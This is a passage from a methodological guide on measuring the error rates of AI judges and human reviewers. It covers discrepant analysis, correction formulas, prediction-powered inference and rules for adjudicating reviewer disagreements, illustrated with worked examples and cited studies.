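Medical researchers had this problem when evaluating new tests for infections. The established test used for comparison also made mistakes, so it seemed unfair to count every disagreement against the new one. Many researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed and corrected the results, a practice known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) showed that this practice had inflated the estimated sensitivity and specificity of DNA-based tests for chlamydia, and that the bias remained even if the third test was perfect.

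The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises test makers against revising results by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. Its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 people. A new test and an established one agree on 211 of them, and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine. Correcting the established test's results for those eight people raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, and rechecking only the disagreements misses those errors.

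Six of those seven people had the disease. The new test actually detected 44 of the 51 people who had it, a sensitivity of 86.3%, but in the corrected results it appears to have detected 45 of 46, or 97.8%. Overall accuracy is distorted less (99.5% instead of 96.4%) because most of the 220 people were healthy. A team looking for rare unsafe answers faces the same problem, since an unsafe answer that both the judge and the benchmark passed will not be counted as unsafe.

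According to the guidance, an unbiased estimate requires a third test that is itself a reference standard, applied to at least some of the agreed cases. The guidance also warns that disputed cases can show which test is right more often but not by how much. That is true of sensitivity, because no one knows how many people in the agreed group have the disease. But disputed cases do show the gap in overall accuracy among the people tested. The new test was right in eight disputed cases and wrong in one, so it was right about seven more people out of 220, or 3.2 percentage points, which is the true gap in the example.

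Similar views appear in later medical papers. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that the practice is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of verification bias, which can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some subjects.

Retesting disputed cases does no harm if the results stay out of the score. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a third test on 86 disputed results, which agreed with the new system 55 times and with the comparison test 31 times. The paper gives these counts but reclassifies nothing, partly because the third test could also be wrong.

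### A review built around two judges' errors

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied two AI judges and used human reviewers to find out whether the judge or the benchmark was wrong when a verdict differed from the benchmark's label. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible label and no explanation. They compared it mainly with GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per verdict. On JudgeBench, 350 pairs of answers to questions in reasoning, coding, mathematics and other subjects, JEV matched the benchmark's label 78.6% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%.

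The review drew on 990 items: 350 from JudgeBench, 400 from RewardBench and 240 from HaluEval. The RewardBench task is to choose the better of two responses. The HaluEval task, as used here, is to decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. The researchers divided the items into three strata.

| Stratum | Items | Items reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one judge matched the label | 108 | 108 |
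| Neither judge matched the label | 55 | 55 |
| Both judges matched the label | 827 | 20 |

Each of the 183 items in the packet had a code that revealed nothing about its origin. The reviewer saw the broad subject, the question, the responses and, for HaluEval, the evidence. The researchers hid the benchmark's label, both judges' verdicts, the stratum and the item's original identifier, and varied the order of paired responses. Only the analysis scripts read the key. The reviewer was allowed to use reference works, calculators and code, but not language models.

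At least one judge had contradicted the benchmark on nearly nine in ten items in the packet. A reviewer who worked this out would still not have known which answer either judge had chosen, so the choice of items revealed little.

The table shows the first stratum, where the judges disagreed with each other. A reviewer could also decline to choose, for instance because both responses were acceptable, and the researchers counted these labels as indecisive. The last two columns give JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in percentage points, across all items from that benchmark.

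| | Disputes | For GPT-6 | For JEV | Indecisive | Gap by benchmark labels | Gap by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 | −14.6 | −16.0 |
| RewardBench | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| HaluEval | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | +0.8 | −2.5 |

Li and colleagues had chosen the JudgeBench gap in advance as their main outcome, and the human labels strongly support it. The benchmark's labels favored JEV in nine of the 69 disputes, but the human labels agreed in only one of those nine. On reasoning questions, the count was 27 to 0 in favor of GPT-6. Bad labels therefore do not explain JEV's low score on JudgeBench.

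This comparison also avoids the bias of discrepant analysis. The two judges gave the same answer on every item outside the first stratum, so those items add nothing to the gap between the judges, whatever the right answer is.

In the second stratum, the 26 items on which neither judge matched HaluEval's label, human reviewers agreed with the judges on 24 and found the HaluEval label wrong. In 23 of those cases, the answer had been labelled hallucinated although the supplied evidence supported it. Replacing HaluEval's labels with the human ones raises JEV's accuracy on the 240 items from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which puts GPT-6 ahead.

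The reversal is more certain than the two accuracy estimates. Both estimates depend on the label being right on the 204 HaluEval items where it matched both judges, and the packet included only six of these. The human labels confirmed all six, but each represents 34 items, so a single error among them would have lowered both estimates by about 14 points. If the label and both judges were wrong on 5% of the 204, JEV's accuracy would be about 92%. Across the three benchmarks, the packet included 20 items where the label matched both judges, and the human labels confirmed 18 and were indecisive on the other two. Li and colleagues rightly describe the corrected accuracies as a sensitivity analysis.

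### The missing second reviewer

The protocol called for two people to label every item, but one member of the research team labelled all 183 and a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, replaced the second person. Li and colleagues recorded this as a departure from their plan. The reviewer and Claude differed on 39 items. One of the paper's authors, who had seen the overall results but not the key to individual items, decided those.

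A person therefore chose every final label, but no second person checked the labels for 144 of the 183 items. This procedure has the same weakness as reviewing only disagreements, because any mistake that the reviewer and Claude shared entered the reference labels without further review. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have the same failings as the judges under test.

The adjudicator's decisions could not have produced the main result. Even if all 15 JudgeBench items the adjudicator decided were among the 69 disputes, and every decision had moved an item from JEV to GPT-6, the count without them would still have been 42 to 16 in GPT-6's favor. On HaluEval the adjudicator decided only three items, so without those decisions at least 21 of the 26 shared "errors" would still have been decided in the judges' favor.

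The RewardBench result is much less certain. The reviewer and Claude agreed on only 58% of the items, with a kappa of 0.29, and the adjudicator decided 21 of the 50. GPT-6's 17–5 lead there could depend a good deal on one author's opinion.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the main limits: the 183 items were not a random audit of the benchmarks, the labellers belonged to the research team, a language model replaced one of two planned human passes, and the adjudicator was an author. The human labels made JEV look worse, which counts against any suspicion that the team favoured it.

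The study also suggests dividing a sample by the judge's own confidence. JEV matched the benchmark on 55.1% of the 214 items about which it was least confident and on 97.8% of the 2,332 about which it was certain. Reviewers would find errors fastest in the least confident group, which held 96 apparent errors. But the certain group was so large that it still held about 51, so a sample needs items from both. On general responses with no reference text to check against, however, JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

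### Correcting the score with known error rates

A team that knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. The flagged items are the true cases that the judge caught plus its false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

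Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example of the 10,000 chatbot answers, the judge flagged 8%, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, half the judge's figure.

The formula can't be used if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate and its verdicts contain no information. The closer the sum is to 1, the smaller the denominator and the more the formula magnifies any error in the numerator.

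Small review samples make the corrected rate very uncertain. When the problem is rare, specificity matters most, because nearly all the answers are safe and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 2.7%, and at 0.96 it would be 5.3%. Sensitivity matters much less here, with values of 0.75 and 0.85 giving corrected rates of 4.3% and 3.8%.

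Suppose the team estimated specificity from 100 safe answers, of which the judge passed 95. The 95% interval for specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. At 89%, false alarms alone would account for more than the 8% of answers flagged, and the formula would return a negative rate. At 98%, it would return about 7.5%. If the team treated the error rates as known and allowed only for sampling error in the verdicts, the interval for the corrected rate would run from 3.3% to 4.7%, which is too narrow.

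Estimating sensitivity takes many labels because the sample must include enough true cases. In the FDA's example, detecting 44 of 51 true cases gives an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. If 4% of answers are unsafe, reviewers would have to label about 1,275 randomly chosen answers to find 51 unsafe ones.

The formula also treats the reviewers' labels as correct. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes methods that allow for a faulty reference, but most of them require knowing the reference's sensitivity and specificity. A team that doesn't know these figures for its reviewers can at least repeat the calculation under several plausible assumptions and report the range of results.

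### Correcting a group of judges at once

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the same equation to correct 14 judges together. Each of the 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged whether every piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of it valid.

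Most of the judges accepted feedback too readily. They typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. This was not apparent from their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

A judge that accepts most invalid feedback makes good and bad models look alike. Suppose it accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. It will pass 93.2% of the feedback from a model whose true validity rate is 86.5%, and 95.0% from one whose true rate is 95.4%. The real gap of 8.9 points shrinks to 1.9. The correction formula can restore the gap, but it also multiplies random errors in the pass rates by almost five.

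Jain and colleagues first tried a simple majority vote of the judges, which did badly, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. They then tried a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Finally, they estimated a validity rate for each of the 14 models and two error rates for each judge together. This gives 42 unknowns and 196 equations, one for each judge's pass rate on each model. Human labels for some of the models constrain the estimates.

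| Method | Largest error in a model's validity rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Joint correction, with five models labelled | 1.2 |

The joint correction needs human labels. Without any, its error was 15.8 points. There were far more equations than unknowns, but agreeable judges of mediocre models can produce much the same pass rates as accurate judges of good ones. The FDA guidance similarly warns that several statistical models for estimating accuracy without a reference standard can fit the data equally well and give very different answers. Labels for a single model were enough to match the minority veto, and labels for two or more did better.

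The 1.2 is not quite comparable with the 2.8. The researchers used five of the six labelled models for calibration, which left only one for testing, so they averaged the errors from six such tests to get the 1.2. The 2.8 is the veto's worst error among the six models. The improvement may therefore be smaller than the factor of two that Jain and colleagues report. The veto also depended on some human labels, which the researchers needed to choose four as the threshold.

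The joint correction is useful to a team that regularly evaluates new models because labels for old models help to score new ones. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the five additional models took 200 hours of human work. But reusing labels works only if each judge makes errors at about the same rate on every model. The researchers call this a strong assumption and accept that a judge's ability to spot bad feedback may depend on which model wrote it.

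### When a judge errs differently on different models

A judge that is harsher on one model than another can create a false difference between their scores, and applying the same correction to both will not remove it. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 10% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of these for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first model but 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second discusses dangerous subjects more frankly without giving unsafe advice. The judge will flag 12.5% of the first model's answers and 17% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the average specificity of 0.925 gives 6.9% and 13.1%, so the second model still appears to give unsafe answers almost twice as often.

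Li and colleagues found good evidence that writing style can affect a judge's errors. They used RM-Bench, which provides each good and bad answer in several styles, from concise to elaborately formatted. The judge JEV chose the better answer 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. If one of two models writes more elaborately, JEV's errors will tend to favour it. GPT-6's accuracy fell much less, from 91.8% to 90.1%, so the size of the problem depends on the judge.

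Judges can also differ widely on the same task, so error rates from someone else's judge are of little use. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models found errors in German letters to cancer patients. Sensitivity ranged from 0.13 to 0.90, depending on the model and prompt. The most sensitive combination had the lowest overall agreement with experts, which suggests that it raised many false alarms.

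Pakull and colleagues also compared human-written discharge summaries with model-written ones. When they reversed the order of a pair, all the judges switched to the model's summary more often than to the human's. One judge switched to the model's in 32% of pairs and to the human's in 2%. Pakull and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards model-written text. But if each reversal moved the human's summary from first place to second, a judge that preferred whichever text came first would behave the same way. The judges were less accurate when the human's summary came second, so the result is better evidence that they favoured the first text than that they favoured model-written text.

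To guard against such differences, a team can draw a separate random sample for each model and estimate the judge's error rates on each, but this multiplies the number of labels needed. A compromise is to pool the samples for a first estimate, then check whether false alarms and missed cases are noticeably more common for one model. With only a few errors per model, this check will detect only large differences.

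### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a large number of AI verdicts with a small number of human labels without assuming that the judge's error rates carry over from other data. The team takes the judge's rate on the full set and adds the average difference between the human label and the verdict in a random sample from that set:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all items + average of (human label − verdict) on the reviewed items

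A label or verdict counts as 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". If reviewers labeled a random 500 of the 10,000 chatbot answers, they would expect to find four unsafe answers that the judge missed and 24 safe ones that it flagged. The average difference, label minus verdict, is (4 − 24) / 500, or −4 percentage points, so the estimated unsafe rate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

In this case, including the judge's verdicts makes the estimate less precise. With them, the margin of error is about 2.0 percentage points either way. Using only the reviewers' labels, the team would find about 20 unsafe answers in 500, also 4%, with a margin of about 1.7 points. The verdicts add more noise than information because unsafe answers are so rare that the judge's mistakes outnumber them.

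A refined version of the method avoids this by multiplying the verdicts by a weight that the team estimates from the sample. In the example, the best weight is about 0.39, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. Reviewers working without the judge would need to label about 700 answers to do as well. With yes-or-no verdicts, the weighted method gives essentially the same result as dividing the reviewed answers into flagged and unflagged groups and weighting each group by its share of all the answers.

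Using the judge's verdicts saves more human labeling when the judge is accurate and neither answer is rare. If half the outputs in a large set belong to a category, and the judge is right 95% of the time with its errors split evenly between false positives and false negatives, 200 human labels combined with the verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 1,000 human labels alone.

A team comparing two models can apply the method to each separately, using a random sample of each model's answers. Each sample measures the judge's errors on the model it came from, so a judge that is harsher on one model no longer biases the comparison. However, the correction depends on accurate human labels. If reviewers and the judge both mistake a dangerous answer for a safe one, the difference between their scores is zero and the error stays in the estimate.

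## Settling disagreements between reviewers

Two reviewers will often label the same item differently. The team then needs a rule for turning their labels into one reference label, and the choice of rule can change the results considerably.

### Four common rules

Under a unanimity rule, an item gets a label only if every reviewer independently chose it. With yes-or-no labels, the team also needs a default for items on which the reviewers disagree. When two reviewers judge whether an answer is safe, a default of "safe" removes false alarms raised by only one of them, and a default of "unsafe" catches unsafe answers that only one of them flagged.

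A majority vote of three reviewers removes both kinds of error if only one reviewer makes them. With more than two possible labels, the vote may produce no winner, because each reviewer can choose a different label. A script can apply either unanimity or majority vote, because neither rule requires anyone to look at an item a second time.

Another option is an adjudicator, a third person who decides only the disputed items. Some adjudicators see just the item and label it themselves, which prevents the reviewers from influencing them. Others also see the two labels and the reviewers' reasons. They can check a detail that one reviewer overlooked, but a confident explanation may sway them.

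The last option is discussion to consensus, in which reviewers see each other's labels and reasons and talk until they agree. This works well for correcting slips, such as a missed sentence, because the reviewer who made one can recognise it at once. It is less reliable when the reviewers understand the category differently.

### How the rule changes the labels

Suppose each reviewer correctly flags 80% of unsafe answers (a sensitivity of 0.80) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (a specificity of 0.90), and that reviewers make errors independently. Two reviewers will both flag 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the unsafe answers and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the safe ones. At least one of them will flag 1 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 96% of the unsafe answers and 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19% of the safe ones. With three reviewers, all three will flag 51.2% of the unsafe answers and exactly two will flag another 38.4%, so a majority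 will flag 89.6%.

The last column of the table shows how often a judge that made no mistakes would agree with the resulting labels.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers labelled unsafe | Agreement with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 170 | 89.0% |
| Both must flag | 0.64 | 0.99 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Either may flag | 0.96 | 0.81 | 267 | 82.5% |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 0.972 | 115 | 96.4% |

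If the true unsafe rate is 10%, the same two reviewers would put it at 7.3% when both must flag an answer and at 26.7% when either can. Under the second rule, a perfect judge would also appear to miss 171 of the 267 answers labelled unsafe.

Requiring two flags works fairly well here because most answers are safe, so false alarms are the main problem. But it misses 36 of the 100 unsafe answers. A team looking for unsafe answers to inspect more closely would do better to accept a flag from either reviewer, which misses only four.

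An adjudicator who is as accurate as the reviewers, and labels from scratch, gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. The reviewers differ on 194 of the 1,000 answers, so the team needs 2,194 labels instead of 3,000. But the adjudicator sees only the answers on which the reviewers differ, so even one who never makes mistakes cannot correct the labels on the four unsafe answers both reviewers missed or the nine safe ones both flagged. Discussion has the same limit if the reviewers discuss only the answers on which they differ.

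These gains shrink when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose one in ten unsafe answers is worded so innocently that every reviewer misses it. If each reviewer still catches 80% of all unsafe answers, each must catch about 89% of the rest. A majority of three then catches 86.9% instead of 89.6%, and adding reviewers cannot raise the figure above 90%.

Shared false alarms do even more damage to the rule that both reviewers must flag an answer. If 5% of safe answers look unsafe to everyone, and each reviewer's specificity is still 0.90, both reviewers will wrongly flag 5.3% of the safe answers (about 47) instead of 1% (about nine).

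### Two defaults in practice

*Tiny Moves* tested whether language models could repair errors planted in descriptions of biological pathways. Two experts and an AI judge each decided whether a planted error remained in each of 20 repaired descriptions. The study counted an error only when both experts flagged it.

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha was 1.00 between the judge and the second expert, and 0.90 both between the two experts and between the judge and the reference labels. With only 20 items, these figures fit one pattern, in which the judge and the second expert agreed on every item and differed from the first expert on one, where they saw an error and the first expert did not. The reference label for that item was therefore "no error", and the judge's verdict counted as a false alarm even though the second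 expert agreed with it.

*Tiny Moves* calls its reference conservative, but whether requiring two reviewers to agree helps or hurts a model depends on what they are flagging. Here a remaining error is a failure by the model under test, so requiring two flags would make that model look better. In the study's second task, the experts marked whether a model had reproduced each step of a pathway correctly. The same rule would credit the model only for steps that both experts marked correct, which would make it look worse. It is clearer to state which outcome the rule favours when reviewers disagree than to call it conservative.

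*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, that has the opposite default. A summary counts as faithful to its article only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency, and otherwise it is labelled "hallucinated". Under this rule, three independent reviewers, each with a specificity of 0.90, would wrongly give that label to 27% of faithful summaries. SummEval's experts must have had a lower false alarm rate, since only 18.4% of all its summaries carry the label.

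In QAGS-C, a smaller collection in the same study, a majority of three experts decides whether each sentence is consistent with the article, and a single inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary count as inconsistent. A difference between the two collections' hallucination rates could therefore come partly from their different rules.

### Measuring agreement before reconciliation

Once reviewers have settled every dispute, they agree on every item, however much they differed at first, so only their original labels show how consistently people can apply the instructions.

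Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, published both the reviewers' original agreement and the final result. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that often answers as if a question's false premise were true, for example when asked for the population of "London, capital of France". They selected 25 wrong answers for which they could detect the right word in the model's internal state. They altered that state to suppress the false word and had the model answer again. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a random alteration. Two people who did not know which alteration had produced each new answer judged whether it was correct.

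For the targeted alteration, the two reviewers agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.68. One counted 13 corrected answers and the other 11. These figures are enough to work out the full set of labels.

| | Second reviewer: corrected | Second reviewer: not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: corrected | 10 | 3 |
| First reviewer: not corrected | 1 | 11 |

Davide and Collovà settled the disputes with three written rules and reported 11 corrections, or 44%. Counting only the answers that both reviewers called corrected would give 40%, and counting those that either reviewer did would give 56%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists, since even the stricter count gives ten corrections, compared with none for the random alteration.

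The reviewers also used a five-level scale that distinguished, for example, partly corrected answers from unchanged ones. They agreed only 68% of the time on this scale, with a kappa of 0.54, so Davide and Collovà based their conclusions on the yes-or-no question. Once the reviewers had reconciled their disagreements, the yes-or-no and five-level labels would have looked equally dependable.

Part of the problem was the category name "no regression". Judging from some labels, a reviewer seemed to have read it as "the answer did not get worse", when it meant that the answer had been right from the start. Davide and Collovà renamed the category "already correct". A team that quietly fixes such labels one by one can easily miss that its instructions caused the disagreement.

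In an earlier round, a language model served as one of the two reviewers. Its kappa with the human was 0.76 on the main yes-or-no question, higher than the 0.68 between two people, but only 0.42 on the five-level scale, where the model used just three of the five labels. If the researchers had chosen their reviewers by agreement on the yes-or-no question, they would have kept the model.

Both rounds ended with the same 11 corrected answers. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but one person seems to have labelled in both rounds, so the second was not fully independent of the first.

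### Disputes that matter and disputes that don't

Some disagreements between reviewers cannot affect a study's conclusion. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on false notices, such as a fake demand for a fee. One part tried a "prebunk", a message that warns the model about misleading claims, gives an example and explains what is wrong with it.

Two reviewers graded 60 replies from the model Gemma-2-27B without knowing which ones came after a warning. A reply scored 2 if it told the user to do the harmful thing itself, 1 if it only treated the notice as true, and 0 if it did neither. The reviewers disagreed on 18 of the 60 replies, for a kappa of 0.54, but 16 of those disagreements were between 1 and 2. In the main analysis, any grade above 0 counted as acting on the notice. By that measure the reviewers disagreed on only two replies, and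 kappa was 0.93.

Kanaan and colleagues chose this simpler question because people could answer it consistently. That is a reasonable basis, but they acknowledge that they chose it after seeing the grades. A trial run on other replies would have let them choose in advance.

The researchers then gave 20 replies to a third person, the adjudicator, who had graded none of them. On ten, the first reviewer's grade differed from an earlier automated grade. On the other ten, the two human reviewers had agreed. The adjudicator did not know that this second group was a check. The researchers would accept the adjudicator's grades only if they matched the existing grades on the second group, and all ten did.

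Mixing in agreed items is a good idea, because an adjudicator who knows that every item is disputed may look for complications. Ten matches are a fairly weak test, though, because an adjudicator who would match only 70% of such grades in the long run could still match all ten by luck.

The choice of which disagreements to adjudicate was less sound. Kanaan and colleagues excluded the automated grades from their analysis because they considered it circular for a language model to grade another model's output. Yet those grades determined which human grades were reviewed again. The adjudicator saw at most ten of the 18 replies on which the reviewers differed, and the researchers used the lower of the two grades for the rest.

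They also recalculated the main result with each set of grades. An odds ratio above 1 means models acted on the notices more often without the prebunk. The calculation includes a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose replies only one person graded.

| Grades used | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers, after adjudication | 3.97 | 0.008 |
| First reviewer alone | 3.50 | 0.016 |
| Second reviewer alone | 3.09 | 0.029 |
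| Automated grading | 2.38 | 0.116 |

All three sets of human grades support the conclusion that the prebunk helped, so that conclusion does not depend on how the researchers settled the disputes.

The prebunk's effect is largest under the adjudicated grades. Kanaan and colleagues describe taking the lower grade as the conservative choice, but a lower grade on a prebunked reply makes the prebunk look more effective. The odds ratios imply that the first reviewer counted nine of Gemma's 20 prebunked replies as acting on the notice and the second counted ten, while the final labels count eight. Since the reviewers disagreed on this question only twice in the whole set, someone seems to have overturned at least one grade they had agreed on. The adjudicator could do this because the ten adjudicated replies were drawn from disagreements with the automated grading, which could include replies that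 both reviewers graded the same way. The change may have been right, but it would go beyond settling a dispute between reviewers.

### Adjudicators who see the models' answers

Atasoy and colleagues suspected that faulty benchmark labels make language models look worse than they are at finding unsupported claims. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the summaries in SummEval and QAGS-C. When the two models' labels and the dataset's label did not all match, two authors relabelled the summary. They covered all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

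The adjudicators first worked separately, but each saw the dataset's label and both models' explanations, including the exact words a model had marked as unsupported. They agreed on 36 of the 41 QAGS-C cases and 83 of the 100 SummEval cases, then discussed the others. If they still disagreed, they took the majority of five labels: their own two, the dataset's and the two models'.

When the two adjudicators disagree, their votes cancel out, and the outcome depends on the two models' labels and the dataset's label. If the models agree with each other, their label wins, and the researchers then grade the models against it. If the models disagree, the dataset's label wins because one of the models must match it.

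The vote cannot have made much difference on QAGS-C. At most five of its 235 summaries went to a vote, so the vote could have changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points, from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's rose by 4.3 points, from 86.0% to 90.2%. Most of Gemini's gain therefore came from labels on which the adjudicators agreed after reading the models' explanations.

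When both models disagreed with the dataset's label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. Anchoring could explain this result, but so could mistakes in the original labels.

The adjudicators did not simply defer to AI, however. Across the two collections, when only one model contradicted the dataset, they sided with Gemini in 26 of 35 cases and with GPT-5 Mini in 4 of 22. Gemini had usually flagged a statement as unsupported, while GPT-5 Mini had usually flagged none. The adjudicators may have been right to favour the claims of error. But marking a phrase as unsupported shows a reader where to look for a fault, which a verdict of "no hallucination" does not, and may also lead them to find fault with a phrase they would otherwise have accepted.

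It would have helped to separate these possibilities if the adjudicators had labeled the summaries before seeing any explanations. A third person would have been a better choice for settling the remaining splits than a vote that included the models. Both adjudicators were also authors, as was the adjudicator in Li and colleagues' study of JEV.

### Two models and a human arbiter

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models to label 800 claims from peer reviews of research papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each decided whether a claim was supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. When they differed, which happened for about 40% of the claims, a human arbiter chose the final label.

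This saves a lot of work, but no person checks the other 60%, where the models may have made the same mistake. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues therefore had two people label 300 of the claims independently and settle their differences by consensus. The original procedure's labels matched the consensus labels on 90.3% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.87. Most of the mismatches were small, such as "supported" instead of "partially supported".

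The 90.3% combines labels on which the models agreed with labels that the arbiter chose. If the arbiter had decided 40% of the 300 claims and made no mistakes, all 29 mismatches would be among the 180 claims on which the models agreed, an error rate of 16%. If the arbiter had made many of the mistakes, the error rate on those claims would be much lower. Reporting the two groups of labels separately would show whether it is safe to skip human review when the models agree.

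The two human reviewers agreed with a kappa of about 0.96, which is very high for claims on which the models often disagreed. They had detailed guidelines with examples and began with a calibration round, in which reviewers can label practice items, compare answers and clear up misunderstandings. If the practice items stay out of the final sample, the team gets many of the benefits of discussion without changing any label in the study.

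An arbiter in a design like this should be free to reject both labels, because with four categories both models can be wrong. Showing the labels in random order without saying who gave them also helps, because the arbiter may otherwise favour a model with a better reputation or, when the first two labellers are people, a senior colleague.

Some teams avoid arbitration by dropping disputed items. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also released a smaller set of 175 claims on which labels based on the paper matched labels based on the authors' discussion with their reviewers. The best model was correct on 53.6% of these, compared with 44.2% of all 800 claims using the paper-based labels. The labels in the smaller set are probably more reliable, but the claims are probably easier too, so a score on them is a weaker guide to performance on ordinary claims.

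### Discussion in a panel

A radiology study illustrates both the value of discussion and the difficulty of measuring it. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all 12,000 answers from 1 (a clinically significant error) to 3 (accurate and complete). Three radiologists scored a random sample of 1,200 answers without seeing Gemini's scores or explanations.

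In a second stage, the same three radiologists met with a senior colleague to settle the discordant cases. This time the panel saw the judge's scores and explanations. In a group of 65 such cases, agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.126 to 0.846 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance.

Agreement was bound to rise, because the panel was meant to reach a consensus on cases picked for disagreement. The increase does not show that the new scores were more accurate. It also does not show what changed the radiologists' minds, because the discussion, the senior colleague and the judge's explanations were all introduced at the same stage.

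The radiologists lowered their scores in ten of the 65 cases after the judge's explanation pointed to a hallucination or an important omission. In one of these cases, their scores for an answer about a trauma report had differed, but they all gave it the lowest score once they noticed what it had left out. They adopted the judge's view in about nine in ten cases but overruled it in six, usually because the judge had penalised acceptable wording.

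Shin and colleagues conclude that the judge provides an "objective baseline" that makes experts more consistent. But people who see the same suggestion may agree more whether or not it is right, as with Schroeder and colleagues' workers. Shin and colleagues also report that individual radiologists initially missed an average of 12.4% of deficiencies. That figure is not an independent measure of the radiologists' performance, because the judge helped determine what counted as a deficiency.

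The effect on the judge's overall result was small. The judge agreed with individual radiologists on 88.8% to 89.9% of answers before the panel met, and with the final labels on 90.5%. Shin and colleagues published the earlier figures, so readers can use the blinded comparison and treat the panel's labels as additional evidence.

The original reviewers on the panel could explain what they had noticed and admit to slips. But they may also have wanted to defend their first scores, and they made up three of the panel's four members. A panel of new people would have been more independent, though it might have had to rediscover details that the original reviewers already knew.

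Rank and persistence can also affect the outcome. A junior reviewer may give way to a senior one without being persuaded, and a persistent reviewer can wear down a colleague who wants to finish. In the study of summaries, two authors senior to the adjudicators reviewed and approved their labels. That may have caught mistakes, but the adjudicators also knew their seniors would check their decisions.

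Teams can look for signs of this in their own records. Suppose two reviewers discuss 20 disputed items. Eight are slips that either person can confirm by rereading the response, and the other 12 are matters of judgment. If one reviewer's view prevails in 11 of those 12, the reference labels largely reflect that person's standard. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time. The dominant reviewer may simply be better at the task, but the team should check whether that is the case before presenting the labels as a joint judgment.

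Some precautions make discussion safer. Reviewers can write down their reasons before they meet, so that nobody has to invent a position in front of a senior colleague. The most junior person can speak first. A reviewer who wants to change a label can point to the passage that justifies it. The group also needs permission to leave an item unresolved, since some items have no single right answer.

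When reviewers discuss a disagreement, they sometimes reinterpret the instructions in a way that may also affect items nobody disputed. Suppose two reviewers decide that a response can be evasive even if it eventually answers the question. They may both have already labelled similar responses "not evasive" under their old interpretation. They need to revisit those too, or the final labels will follow one standard for disputed items and another for the rest.

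Reviewers can also discuss disagreements to understand them, without changing any labels. In the second task of *Tiny Moves*, the experts agreed closely about whether the right starting molecules were present (alpha 0.93), but the judge agreed much less with their joint label (0.41). When the researchers went over the labels with the experts, they found two causes. The experts wanted a model to name a whole molecular complex, but the judge accepted its parts. The judge also rejected specific members of a protein family that the experts accepted as examples. The team can use these explanations to improve the judge's instructions while leaving the original agreement figures unchanged.

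### Keeping a log

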